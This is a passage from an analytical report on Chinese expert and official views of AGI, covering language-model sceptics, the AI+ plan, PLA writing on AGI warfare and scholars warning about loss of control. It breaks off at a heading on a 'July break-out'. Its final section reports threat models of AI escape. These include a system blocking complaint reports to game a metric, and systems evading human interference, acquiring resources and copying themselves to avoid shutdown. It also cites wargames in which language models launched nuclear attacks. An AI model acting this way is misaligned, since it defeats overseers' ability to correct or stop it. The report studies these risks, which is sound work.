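Zhu thinks the three parts have to develop together. He also thinks extra data can't take an agent beyond what its architecture allows, just as training can't give an animal abilities that its brain can't support. That is plausible for animals, but nobody has established where the limit lies for today's language models, and predictions that they were about to reach it have often been wrong.

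According to Qian, the institute wants agents to develop values from human examples. Hannas and colleagues expect the agents to be given the Party's values too, and infer that this makes the approach attractive to leaders who find chatbots hard to censor. Zhu himself argues that people won't trust AI in important work unless it shares their values.

The institute has written an operating system (TongOS) and a programming language (TongPL) for such agents. Its showpiece is an agent called TongTong, whose name repeats the *tong* of 通用. TongTong 3.0 appeared in March 2026 with better spatial, cognitive and social skills, together with TongBrain, software that connects such agents to robots.

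To evaluate such agents, Zhu's team devised the Tong Test, modelled on tests of infant development. It covers five areas of ability (vision, language, cognition, movement and learning) and five levels of value, from basic self-interest to the values of a group. By the team's own measure, some of TongTong's abilities have reached the level of a five- or six-year-old. 肖 also reports that TongTong came first in the world in an unnamed "authoritative" evaluation and, on six tasks, beat models including GPT-5, which was almost a year old by then.

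These results are hard to assess because the people who built the agent also designed the test. A machine with a six-year-old's common sense would be a real achievement, but Zhu hasn't shown that the method can go on to produce a machine that does adult work, much of which language models already do. 晓静 leaves open whether the approach is far-sighted or an academic bet that still needs verification, and notes that TongTong doesn't yet have a working business.

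Zhu now describes social intelligence as the last barrier to AGI. By this he means reading people's intentions, understanding hints, and knowing who owes what to whom. He says that every large model fails completely at this, which is an overstatement. Hannas and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Zhu, acknowledge that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on tests of reasoning about other people's mental states, which suggests that at least some of this skill improves with scale.

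### Overpromising and the "hundred models"

A scientist can find language models useful and still think that their promoters oversell them. Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people generalise from isolated successes, ignore the conditions that made them possible, and end up promising too much. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes both Mei and Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the agency that regulates China's internet, who thought in 2025 that large models were still far from being real tools of production.

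Zhu also offers a political explanation, arguing that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington have jointly promoted a story about an AGI race, which draws the world's money and talent to America. If the bubble bursts, he says, investors will lose their money but the United States will keep the data centres and engineers, as it kept its fibre-optic cables after the dot-com crash. Meanwhile, he says, Chinese conferences invite American experts to explain American ideas, and Chinese researchers polish other people's theories. His list of past Chinese bubbles includes face recognition, the metaverse, the "battle of the hundred models" in 2023 and embodied AI, although he builds software for robots himself. Zhu also has an interest in this argument, since his institute competes for attention and money with the companies he criticises.

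Robin Li of Baidu objected to the hundred models for a different reason. In November 2023, he called the repeated development of foundation models (the large general models on which other software runs) "a tremendous waste of social resources". He wanted developers to share a few such models and build many applications on them, whereas Zhu wanted them to try other kinds of AI. Li had a commercial reason to prefer fewer competing models, because Baidu already had one. His advice looks worse in hindsight, because it would have discouraged newcomers such as DeepSeek, which was founded that year.

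Li said in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. Two months later, Liang gave his range of two to ten years.

### Learning from the physical world

Most of the scientists in the table want AI to learn by sensing and acting, which researchers call embodiment. It is also the basis of the self-improvement loop that Zhang Peng and other founders describe, and Qian finds the same idea among scientists. Each round of action and feedback produces data that no one had to write down first. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence argues that the industry is starting to move from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world.

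Scientists disagree about when AGI research should incorporate robots. Zhang Bo, who pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, expects three stages: language models interact with people, then agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally robots interact with the physical world. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory also puts embodiment last. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who heads Tsinghua's AI college, considers embodiment crucial for understanding the physical world but thinks that large models will remain the core. Zheng Nanning sees AGI as machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to their physical and social surroundings. He briefed the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, so the leadership has at least heard this view directly.

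Qian points out that the theory suits China's circumstances. If AGI depends mainly on computing power, American chip controls are a serious obstacle. If it depends on data from robots, China's factories are an advantage, and local governments already fund "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, some of them under remote human control. The theory's convenience doesn't make it false, but it is slow to test, because a program can attempt a coding problem thousands of times while a robot is still learning to fold a shirt. In *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049*, ruima summarises a report that identifies clumsy hands, a poor sense of touch and too little training data as the three bottlenecks for general-purpose robots.

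Martin Chorzempa, whom Thompson interviewed, calls himself "an outlier" for believing that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people assume. He cites DeepSeek's and Moonshot's stated goals and other labs' earnings calls. Zhipu's announcements in September 2026 support his view. Qian's account probably describes the professors better than the companies, which can make money from better coding agents whatever they believe about robots.

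The largest experiment linked to this school is in Wuhan, a city of factories and universities in central China. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there. In 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform to bring AI into the city's industries. In November 2022, Peking University set up a Wuhan institute, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

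The simulator is a virtual city whose inhabitants are software agents. Its developers combine data about individuals, groups and public services, give the agents values and needs, and let millions of them interact. Officials could test a policy in the simulator before imposing it on people. In 2026, 肖 reported that the simulator used anonymised data on about a million residents and was helping with traffic jams, risk warnings and policy evaluation in the development zone, and with shipping at the Three Gorges.

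Hannas and colleagues think the developers' larger aim is for AI to grow more intelligent by managing a city and learning from its people, until it becomes AGI. Some of the developers' statements support this reading, and the national science foundation's 2025 funding guide called for research on simulations of this kind. But the simulator's reported uses are ordinary urban management, and no published evidence shows that running it has made any agent more generally capable. "Embodied" is also a loose description, because a simulated city gives an agent no more of a body than a video game does. The Wuhan project is also a weak example of rejecting language models, because its platform's main product, Zidong Taichu, is a large multimodal model with a claimed 100 billion parameters.

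### How common the doubts are

Hannas and colleagues also searched for doubts in the research literature. They found 78 papers on AGI and language models by Chinese researchers since 2021, discarded 15 as off topic, and picked out 24 that addressed weaknesses keeping language models from general intelligence. Many of the 24 came from the country's top institutions. The papers show that prominent researchers are working on these weaknesses, but not what share of researchers consider language models a dead end, because people who want to improve language models also write about their faults.

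*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the best-known Chinese opinion survey. It was published in March 2023, but respondents answered between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng Yi works, helped to run the survey. It had 13 questions about "strong AI", a term that covered both human-level AI and superintelligence. The team distributed the questionnaire partly through WeChat and received 1,032 valid replies. Only 29% of respondents worked in AI research or development, while 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% in other occupations. The team also invited 63 experts with honours from Chinese AI and computing organisations.

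| Question | All respondents | Experts with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Can strong AI be achieved? | More than 76% yes among AI professionals, with similar results in other groups | 81% yes |
| Should people develop it? | 77% yes | 79% yes |
| Does it pose an existential risk to humanity? | 68% yes | 72% yes |
| Can it coexist harmoniously with people? | About 69% yes | 69% yes |

Most respondents wanted to build strong AI, though they also thought it might threaten human survival. The most popular date for its arrival was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun report that about 89% expected strong AI by "after 2120" or earlier, and infer that Chinese respondents were somewhat less optimistic than foreign experts. But the 89% doesn't support that comparison, because "after 2120" has no end date and the figure therefore includes everyone who gave a date. A separate question asked the honoured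 experts which animal's intelligence an autonomous AI could match by 2030. The fruit fly got 21% of the answers, the rat 16% and humans 5% (three people).

Fu cites this survey as evidence that most Chinese experts have negative attitudes towards language models, and calls scepticism the prevailing consensus. The survey had no questions about language models, and its respondents strongly favoured developing far more powerful AI. Fu does note that the survey came out before the first Chinese chatbot and that some experts may have changed their minds.

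No comparable survey of Chinese researchers seems to have appeared since then. The more recent report that ruima summarises predicts superintelligence in 2049, but it describes visions of the future and doesn't measure how many experts hold each view. The balance of expert opinion in 2026 is therefore unknown.

### The Marxist argument about machine thought

Some Chinese philosophers argue that no machine can have real intelligence, whatever its design. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*, translates one such argument by Wang Weiguang, president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Wang starts from the Marxist principle that thought reflects social existence. People come to think as they do by working, living together and inheriting a culture, which Marxists call social practice. AI is a product of that practice but doesn't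 take part in it as a conscious subject. Wang concludes that AI lacks the self-awareness and the social and historical character of human thought, and differs from it in essence.

Zhu also thinks that something human is missing from language models, but he treats this as a design problem. In his view, a machine with the right values and architecture would be intelligent, whereas in Wang's view it would still only be imitating thought. Zhu has described the mechanism of intelligence as "subjective idealism", a phrase that Marxist materialists normally use as a criticism.

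Wang's argument implies very little about what AI can do. A calculator has never taken part in social practice, but it does arithmetic better than the people who made it. Similarly, a machine with no "real" thought could still write software, run a laboratory or put an accountant out of work. Wang accepts that AI can "greatly surpass human thought" and will replace it in more and more activities. But he argues that it will be difficult for AI to replace human thought completely, because human thought also keeps developing.

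The argument implies a limit on AI's capability only if some useful task requires social practice. For instance, perhaps nobody can judge what is fair in a village land dispute without having lived among neighbours. This is an empirical question, and an AI that handled such disputes well would be strong evidence against the claim. A defender could reply that the AI had merely absorbed the results of other people's practice. That might preserve the philosophical point, but the AI would still be able to settle the disputes.

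Wang also concludes that because people can create AI, they will surely be able to control it. This doesn't follow from the rest of the argument. People have struggled to control many of the things they created, including financial markets, even though those things can't think.

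## AI as a source of national strength: planners, strategists and military writers

The officials who plan China's economy want AI to raise output, speed up research and strengthen the armed forces, and they mostly plan to do this by spreading it through the economy. They care little whether a machine can really think, and reaching AGI before the Americans is at most a secondary goal in what they have published.

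Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose one country's AI makes its users 30% more productive but reaches only 10% of the workforce, while another country's weaker AI adds 15% and reaches 70%. If all workers initially produce the same amount, the first country's output rises 3% and the second's rises 10.5%. But if AGI made the first country's users ten times as productive, its output would rise 90%. So the case for spreading AI widely is strong as long as no country gets a jump that large.

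### New quality productive forces

Party writers express this idea in Marxist terms. Marxists call the workers, tools and materials that a society uses to make things its productive forces. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms after Mao, treated technology as a productive force in its own right. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) credits this insight with eventually making China the world's second-largest economy.

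Xi's current phrase for growth driven by advanced technology is "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力). In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Creemers explains that the policy mostly involves upgrading existing industries, especially those that China needs for self-sufficiency.

China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, describes the core sign of these forces as a rise in total factor productivity. This is the part of economic growth that extra equipment and extra labour don't explain, and economists usually estimate it as a remainder:

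growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

If output grows by 5%, capital by 8% and labour not at all, and capital earns half of national income, then capital accounts for four percentage points of the growth and total factor productivity for the remaining one. A city that buys servers increases its capital as soon as they arrive, but it raises total factor productivity only if people use them to produce more than the extra capital would normally yield.

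Xi set out the leadership's priorities for AI at the Politburo study session of 25 April 2025. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that he wanted AI development to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". He listed China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to use AI and a large market. But he told his colleagues to "face disparities head-on" and concentrate on advanced chips and basic software. He also wanted China to make its own breakthroughs in basic theory.

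In one of the strongest official claims about the stakes of AI, Yin Hejun, the science minister, called it the "largest variable" in how countries' overall strength is changing, and said that rivalry between great powers now centres on it. He was writing in the internet regulator's magazine after Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. In the essay, which the consultancy Concordia AI covered in its newsletter AI Safety in China, Yin gave development and governance equal weight but warned that bad governance could suppress innovation.

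*首场部长通道 纵论发展向新向优* (杨 and 陈, 2026) reports that Yin told reporters in March 2026 he wanted to open a channel from strong science to strong industry, then to a strong economy and a strong country. In this account, research adds to national strength only if it leaves the laboratory. China spent more than 3.92 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 2.8% of GDP.

Others put more emphasis on rivalry. Gao Wen, who directs Pengcheng Laboratory, a research partner of Huawei, wrote *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* for *People's Daily* in February 2025. In the version reposted by Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology site, he calls AI the "strategic high ground" of great-power competition and writes that whoever gains the lead in it will have more say in the world. This is a reason to be ahead in AI generally, and it doesn't depend on a single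 decisive invention.

### The AI+ plan

In August 2025 the State Council published "AI+", its plan to put AI into almost every part of Chinese life. The name recalls the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015, in which AI was only the eleventh sub-item. Geopolitechs illustrates the older policy with food delivery, where the internet connected diners with restaurants and riders but didn't change the meals. AI+ is more ambitious because the State Council wants AI to change the work itself, including how scientists do research and how factories make decisions.

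In its opinions on the initiative, the State Council (2025) names six fields:

| Field | Examples of what the government wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for scientific research, shared datasets, faster engineering |
| Industry | AI in design, production and services, and smart farm machinery |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, household robots |
| People's livelihoods | AI tutors, help with medical diagnosis, care for the elderly |
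| Governance | City management, disaster warnings, public security, government paperwork |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology and help for developing countries |

The State Council wants use of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it didn't specify whether these are percentages of people, households or companies. The choice matters because a manufacturer could help meet a target for devices by adding an assistant to every phone, whether or not anyone used it to produce more. The goal for 2035, that China should have fully entered a "smart society", is even vaguer.

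The government is more specific about its means, promising long-term investment, public procurement, better coordination of computing power and support for Chinese chips. It also encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. On jobs, it mostly promises training and new kinds of work. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a later policy translated by CSET, calls for 1,000 model companies and two or three firms powerful enough to lead a global "ecosystem".

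Most of the detail in the AI+ plan concerns the use of AI, but the State Council also wants AI to speed up "from zero to one" discoveries. It supports research into several kinds of model architecture, which should please scientists such as Zhu Songchun. The Jamestown Foundation argues that officials believe frontier breakthroughs and widespread use reinforce each other, and the plan is consistent with that view.

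Some Chinese writers would go further and stop giving priority to "0 to 1" breakthroughs. Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* presents the argument that China has a comparative advantage in going from "1 to 10" because of its huge market, complete supply chains and system for mobilising national resources. This resembles Yao Shunyu's case for catching up once the path is clear.

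### Di Dongsheng's plan to win the world's users

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, has turned the preference for applications into a strategy for beating the United States. He studies the politics of money and regularly exchanges views with officials at the economic planning agency and several ministries. In *China's AI Strategy* (September 2025), Di said Americans expect a general model to achieve sudden enlightenment and become a god, and likened them to Daoists seeking immortality. He compared Chinese AI to an old craftsman who keeps getting better at particular trades.

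His strategy works roughly as follows:

1. Chinese companies build specialised AI for mines, ports, hospitals and workshops. Customers pay for it because it cuts costs, so the companies don't have to live on investors' hopes.
2. Chinese developers also release general models openly. Foreigners can use them cheaply or free, which makes it harder for American companies to charge monopoly prices.
3. The state uses subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. The products include self-driving cars, household robots, teaching systems, surgical systems and even systems for military operations.
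4. The more than six billion people who live outside China and the United States supply data and revenue, and Chinese companies use both to improve their AI faster.
5. Meanwhile, China builds its own chips, keeps its best mathematicians at home and benefits from having more electricity.

Di compares the use of open models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built up strength in rural areas before attacking the centres of power. He also expects the American AI boom to end in a crash by 2030. He says investors are paying for a singularity that may never come, because AI might keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

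Di gives weak evidence for his first step. He describes a visit to MegaRobo, a profitable company that automates laboratories, where two robotic arms could make a thousand drinks a day and the human manager only restocked supplies. One profitable company doesn't show that Chinese AI firms in general make money from customers. Asia Society found in mid-2026 that text and general-assistant services earned Chinese AI laboratories little at home, and that their growth had come to depend mainly on foreign demand. This contradicts Di's picture of a domestic industry that supports itself with revenue, but it supports his view that foreign markets are important.

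The fourth step also does not necessarily follow from the second. If a hospital in Kenya downloads an open Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, the developer receives neither fees nor patient data. Chinese companies would have to sell the hospital something else, such as cloud services or equipment, and the Kenyan government might still require the data to stay in the country. Free models can bring China users, engineers and goodwill without the data that Di considers decisive.

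Di's case is stronger on energy. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, reports that China has twice the energy capacity of the United States and plans power stations and data centres together. Many of the data centres are in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. Di adds that if Americans turn to solar, wind and batteries to expand their electricity supply, they will depend on Chinese supply chains. But electricity can't replace missing chips, and China Electronics News admits that computing power is still in short supply.

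Di expects American companies to have fewer but better researchers, while China has a longer "bench". He worries that high American salaries will keep drawing away the best Chinese researchers. He attributes Chinese success partly to an inborn ethnic talent for mathematics, citing photographs of olympiad winners. Photographs can't distinguish inherited talent from the effects of schooling and selection, and his strategy doesn't depend on the claim. According to Yu, half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, so where they choose to work matters a great deal.

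Later evidence gives less support to Di's doubts about the technology. He wrote that some firms found AI slower than human programmers at writing code. Five months later, AI was writing most of MiniMax's new code. In the same essay, Di predicts that robots will build and repair other robots and that few people will have jobs. If he is right, the technology would be close to what the American investors are paying for, though they could still lose money by paying too much or too early.

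Official policy has moved in a similar direction, though its language is more diplomatic. In his speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*), Xi supported open source, promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and announced AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and BRICS. He also welcomed the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. This does not show that Di influenced Xi. The AI+ plan came out before Di's essay, and two other academics, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, had proposed sharing models and training data through regional organisations soon after ChatGPT appeared.

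In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer sees open source as a chance for China to make the world dependent on its technology. Poorer countries that can't afford American models may find the offer attractive. But Schaefer wants to see more countries join before believing the new organisation matters, and notes that openness is under pressure because large models are expensive to train and become more dangerous to release as they improve. If Chinese companies closed their best models, Di's cheapest way of winning users would disappear.

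### The case that the frontier decides

Other strategists think that falling behind at the frontier could be very hard to reverse. Huang and Yao argued that generative AI would reshape the balance of power and divide the world into AI "haves and have-nots". Xi has described the AI revolution as a chance to "overtake on the curve", as a racing driver does on a bend. Arcesati and Creemers report that Huang and Yao thought overtaking would be difficult, because the technology favoured monopolies and the United States was using its lead to preserve its hegemony.

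*美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (2025) applies a similar argument explicitly to AGI. Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote it for a project commissioned by the science ministry. They studied Stargate, the American programme of giant AI data centres that OpenAI and its partners launched in January 2025. They believe its purpose is to speed up AGI research by combining government, companies and research institutions, and so consolidate American technological dominance. They expect tighter restrictions on technology, fiercer competition in foreign markets and a struggle for the best researchers.

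Li and Yang recommend more money for research, breakthroughs in core technology and support for a variety of approaches. They also want faster adoption in industry and wider international cooperation, so in practice their advice overlaps with AI+. Di thinks the Americans may waste a fortune pursuing AGI, while Li and Yang fear that the same spending could leave the United States dominant.

The case for AGI being decisive is strongest if AGI can do research. The country that had it could use it to design better chips, weapons and AI, and so extend its lead to new fields. It could also keep its best system to itself. Another country that was good at spreading technology would then have no equally good system to spread, even if its factories and hospitals were ready to use one.

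The military value of a lead in AGI depends on how long the lead lasts and how quickly new ideas can be turned into weapons. If rivals catch up in six months, and new weapons still take years to test and build, an AGI monopoly might end before it changed the military balance. In that case, China's factories would be a large advantage. They would matter less if AGI also automated the testing and building.

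Cai Cuihong of Fudan University doubts that China or the United States can easily pull away from the other. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?"), Cai accepts that AI strengthens traditional power politics by increasing military and economic capability, but argues that it also ties rivals together through supply chains, common dangers and international research communities. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition". Both countries would lose something if these ties were cut, although American chip controls show that governments will cut some of them when they think the stakes are high enough.

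### AGI in the army's newspaper

The most serious treatment of AGI by Chinese strategists is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published on 21 January 2025 in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng argue that AGI will disrupt warfare more than mechanisation or digital networks did. Both work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Their article is a signed essay on the newspaper's forum page, so it carries some authority but isn't military doctrine.

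The newspaper's editor introduces AGI as "a form of intelligence on par with that of humans". Rong and Hu give the Chinese term once and then use the English acronym. Their translator takes this as a sign that they mean human-level AI and not merely general-purpose software. But they are inconsistent, later describing large language models as a "representative form of AGI" and citing current military uses of AI as evidence for what AGI will do.

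They challenge the view that AI is only an "enabling" technology, which improves existing weapons without causing a military revolution. Cyberweapons once inspired hopes of such a revolution and, they say, turned out to be somewhat overrated. They think AGI is different because it reacts far faster than people, knows far more and, above all, accelerates science and technology.

Chinese military writers expect AGI to give autonomous weapons advanced intelligence, letting them attack quickly and in swarms that defenders would struggle to stop. Commanders would also use AI for intelligence analysis, decisions, training and logistics. But machines that act this fast leave very little room for political manoeuvre, and commanders would have to decide whether a person must approve each attack or the system can act alone.

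Rong and Hu then ask whether better information could end war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars start because the two sides misjudge each other's strength or will, so a machine that estimated both accurately might prevent them. Rong and Hu reply that some wars have other causes, that AGI's own unpredictability would create an "artificial intelligence fog", and that accurate predictions could make leaders overconfident. Most importantly, they argue, if attackers have a large advantage, the best defence is to strike first.

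An example with invented numbers shows how AGI could make a first strike more likely even if neither of two rival governments becomes more aggressive. Suppose each values peace at 1, a war that it starts at 0.6 and a war that its enemy starts at 0.1. If *p* is the chance that the enemy will attack, the average value of waiting is (1 − *p*) + 0.1*p*, so striking first looks better once *p* exceeds about 44%. If AGI raises the value of striking first to 0.8 and cuts the value of being struck to zero, the threshold falls to 20%.

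Nuclear weapons complicate this, because the threat of retaliation makes starting a war much less attractive. Rong and Hu give mutual nuclear destruction as the standard example of an "ultimate deterrent" and ask whether AGI could become another. They see a dilemma, because the threat is less frightening if people keep control of the decision to fire, but giving up that control means machines decide who lives and dies. They cite wargame research in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral starting position. Rong and Hu don't consider whether AGI could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, which might matter more than anything else for deterrence.

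Rong and Hu also think that AGI could win wars without much fighting. It could produce deepfakes, falsify what commanders see and turn public opinion before a conflict starts. One side might even use simulations to show the other that resistance is hopeless. They conclude that this would still be war, because its purpose would still be to force an enemy to submit.

They argue that "human nature" (人性), a product of culture, history, behaviour and values, will be very hard for machines to copy, so people can't leave all ethical and political decisions to AI. They add that AGI can't grasp the practical side of the science of war, which resembles Wang Weiguang's argument that machines take no part in social practice. The objection to his argument applies here too, because a system that didn't understand war as a soldier does could still defeat one. Their case for human control is better when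 it rests on moral responsibility and the risk of misuse, because those reasons hold however capable the machine becomes.

The article ends with advice to learn how to cooperate with AGI and to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". Few public articles appear to have followed up on it. According to the translator, PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement, using DeepSeek's models and connecting AI to command and surveillance systems. The lack of public articles shows only that PLA writers stopped debating AGI openly, since the PLA could be discussing it in secret.

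### The wars of the present

In a short afterword to the article, Ye Chaoyang is more cautious. Ye cites Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. Ye says engineers trying to get from specialised to general AI keep thinking they are 90% of the way there, then find they have barely passed 10%. Ye still describes military AI largely in terms of "enabling applications", a concept Rong and Hu consider too weak. All three agree that China should prepare, but Ye gives officers less reason to expect sudden change.

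In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article in *Qiushi* on six kinds of threat to China, including the technology contest between great powers. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) quotes his remarks on the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. Chen said AI was used there to combine intelligence, support decisions, recognise targets, fight and conduct "cognitive warfare", which means influencing how people think. He said this showed AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare and human civilisation.

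None of those uses requires AGI. A program that recognises a missile launcher in a satellite photograph can save an intelligence officer hours, even if it can do nothing else. Chen's example therefore supports the planners' view that an organisation, in this case an army, becomes stronger by spreading existing AI through its work. He wanted security work to move from reacting to threats towards early warning and "proactive shaping". In September 2026 he also wrote about the danger that people could lose control of AI.

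### Duplicated projects and missing productivity

The planners' approach has critics in China, some of whom advise the government. They most often complain that provinces copy each other. Fu quotes the Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region with little AI industry, as saying that the region "cannot be absent" from the field. Wang Yong, an economist at Peking University, says some local governments now regard traditional industries as outdated.

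Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, warns that local tax breaks and direct investment in fashionable industries will create too much capacity. Tan Tieniu, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sees no need for every province and city to build the same things, and expects those that do to end up with "a tangle of bad debts". In July 2025, Xi complained that officials always proposed the same few projects, in AI, computing power and electric cars, and asked whether every province should be developing these industries.

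Xi's question and the AI+ plan conflict less than they seem to, because a hospital in Guangxi can use AI without Guangxi having its own AI industry, just as it can use scanners made elsewhere. Software is especially cheap to copy, so a country needs far fewer model developers than users. But an official can show visitors a new data centre more easily than a 5% improvement in a hospital's efficiency. *People's Daily* has urged provinces to build on local strengths, but as long as Beijing treats AI as a national priority, local officials will have reason to want visible projects labelled as AI.

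Defenders of competition can reply that waste is unavoidable in the search for good companies, since nobody knows in advance which will succeed. China's electric-car industry had much duplicated investment and still produced world-class manufacturers. Rebecca Arcesati, introducing Di's essay, says that China's economy is designed to tolerate inefficiency and falling profits. The case for tolerating waste is stronger for many rival companies than for many half-empty data centres, because a failed company may at least have tried something new.

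Spreading AI also requires people who understand both the software and the industry that uses it, and Chinese institutions make it hard for them to move between universities and companies. Xue Lan said in 2021 that professors could usually take temporary posts in companies, but that universities often refused people who wanted to return from industry. In a more recent survey by Nanjing University researchers, which Fu also reports, nearly 58% of companies considered traditional university teaching inadequate for their needs.

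Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, questions whether China's heavy investment in AI is making the economy more productive. In July 2025 Wu saw no matching improvement across the economy and compared this to the Solow paradox, named after the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Tencent Research Institute likewise argued that much of the growth linked to AI came from the investment itself. Building a data centre, for example, raises GDP during construction even if nobody uses it afterwards.

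This objection challenges the central argument of the official case. If new quality productive forces are marked by a rise in total factor productivity, then servers, model companies and smartphones don't count as success until they raise it. Xi's figure of at least 1 trillion yuan for the country's core smart-economy industries measures the size of the sector but doesn't show whether it has raised productivity.

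The planners' best reply is that it is too early to tell. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years reorganising their work around computers. Fu also notes that AI-related spending was still less than 1% of China's GDP, so even a good return on it would be hard to detect in national statistics. Wu made the comparison before the AI+ plan and before AI agents became widely useful. To answer it, the planners would need to show that firms and public services that adopt AI produce more than similar ones that don't, after subtracting the cost of the AI.

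## The view that advanced AI could escape human control

China's planners and strategists mostly assume that whoever builds a powerful AI system will be able to control it, but some well-connected Chinese scholars doubt this. Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan have warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, and in November 2026 the Party's theory journal printed a similar warning. Two months earlier, however, official voices had dismissed American versions of this warning as fearmongering.

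### Zeng Yi's case for going slowly

Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily* published a dialogue between him and one of its commentators about why superintelligence had become a worldwide concern. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) gives excerpts in English.

Zeng considers AGI a tool with many uses. Superintelligence, in his view, would be more like a living thing, because it would surpass people in every respect, develop a consciousness of its own and often think in ways that people couldn't follow. He fears a chain of events that goes roughly like this:

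1. A superintelligent system has goals that differ slightly from human values.
2. Its abilities amplify the difference, so that a small error leads to a catastrophe.
3. The usual method of correction fails. Developers now train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, but a person can't reliably rate a plan that they don't understand.
4. By the time people notice, they can't reverse what has happened.

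The argument doesn't require an AI system to be conscious or to have ill will. If a power company told a system to reduce the number of blackouts that customers report, a weak system might improve the repair schedule, while a much stronger one might find it easier to stop the reports from getting through.

Zeng hopes that superintelligence can develop its own empathy, altruism and moral intuition rather than merely obey external rules. Nobody knows how to build this, or how to tell real altruism from a good imitation. Even if it worked, people would be relying on the machine's own morality, which might lead it to refuse their orders. Zeng's approach differs considerably from the official Chinese position that AI must always remain under human control.

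He wants governments to put safety first, avoid an arms race and set up an effective international institution that builds on the scientific panel and dialogue the United Nations created in August 2025. He says countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent "reckless development of superintelligence" without rules. He would rather "slow down a bit" than risk irreversible harm, but the excerpts don't specify how much slower or under what conditions development could speed up again.

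### Andrew Yao and Xue Lan

The Economist reported in 2024 that Yao considered AI a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. That year he and Xue joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and about twenty others in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science*.

They worry about systems that pursue a harmful goal on their own and treat human interference as an obstacle. Such a system could win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and influence important decisions. It might also copy itself onto servers around the world so that nobody could switch it off. This mechanism is more concrete than Zeng's and doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious.

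Their demands are also more concrete. They want companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and developers to be required to show that their systems are safe. They want governments to be ready to license the most capable systems, restrict what those systems can do unsupervised, and halt development if dangerous abilities appear. Some rules would tighten automatically when AI reached a set milestone, so governments wouldn't have to agree in advance on when that would happen.

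Yao and Xue also signed the statement on red lines that Chinese and Western scientists drafted in Beijing in March 2024. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Chinese companies' work on recursive self-improvement will come closer to crossing that line if people check less and less of it.

Xue approaches the problem as a scholar of government. He chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which called in 2019 for "agile governance", meaning rules that officials keep revising as the technology changes. He has often pointed out that regulators move more slowly than developers and know less about what the systems can do. On this view, people could lose control of AI because the officials responsible didn't understand what they were supposed to control, even if no machine outwitted anyone. He wants quicker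 rule-making and better coordination between the many international bodies that deal with AI.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Chinese signatories included Yao and Zhang Yaqin, the former Baidu president. Zhang doubts that language models understand the physical world, but he still wants to prohibit what better methods might produce. The condition about public support would be hard to apply in China, where voters can't remove the government and censors decide how much criticism of it they see.

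### The July break-out

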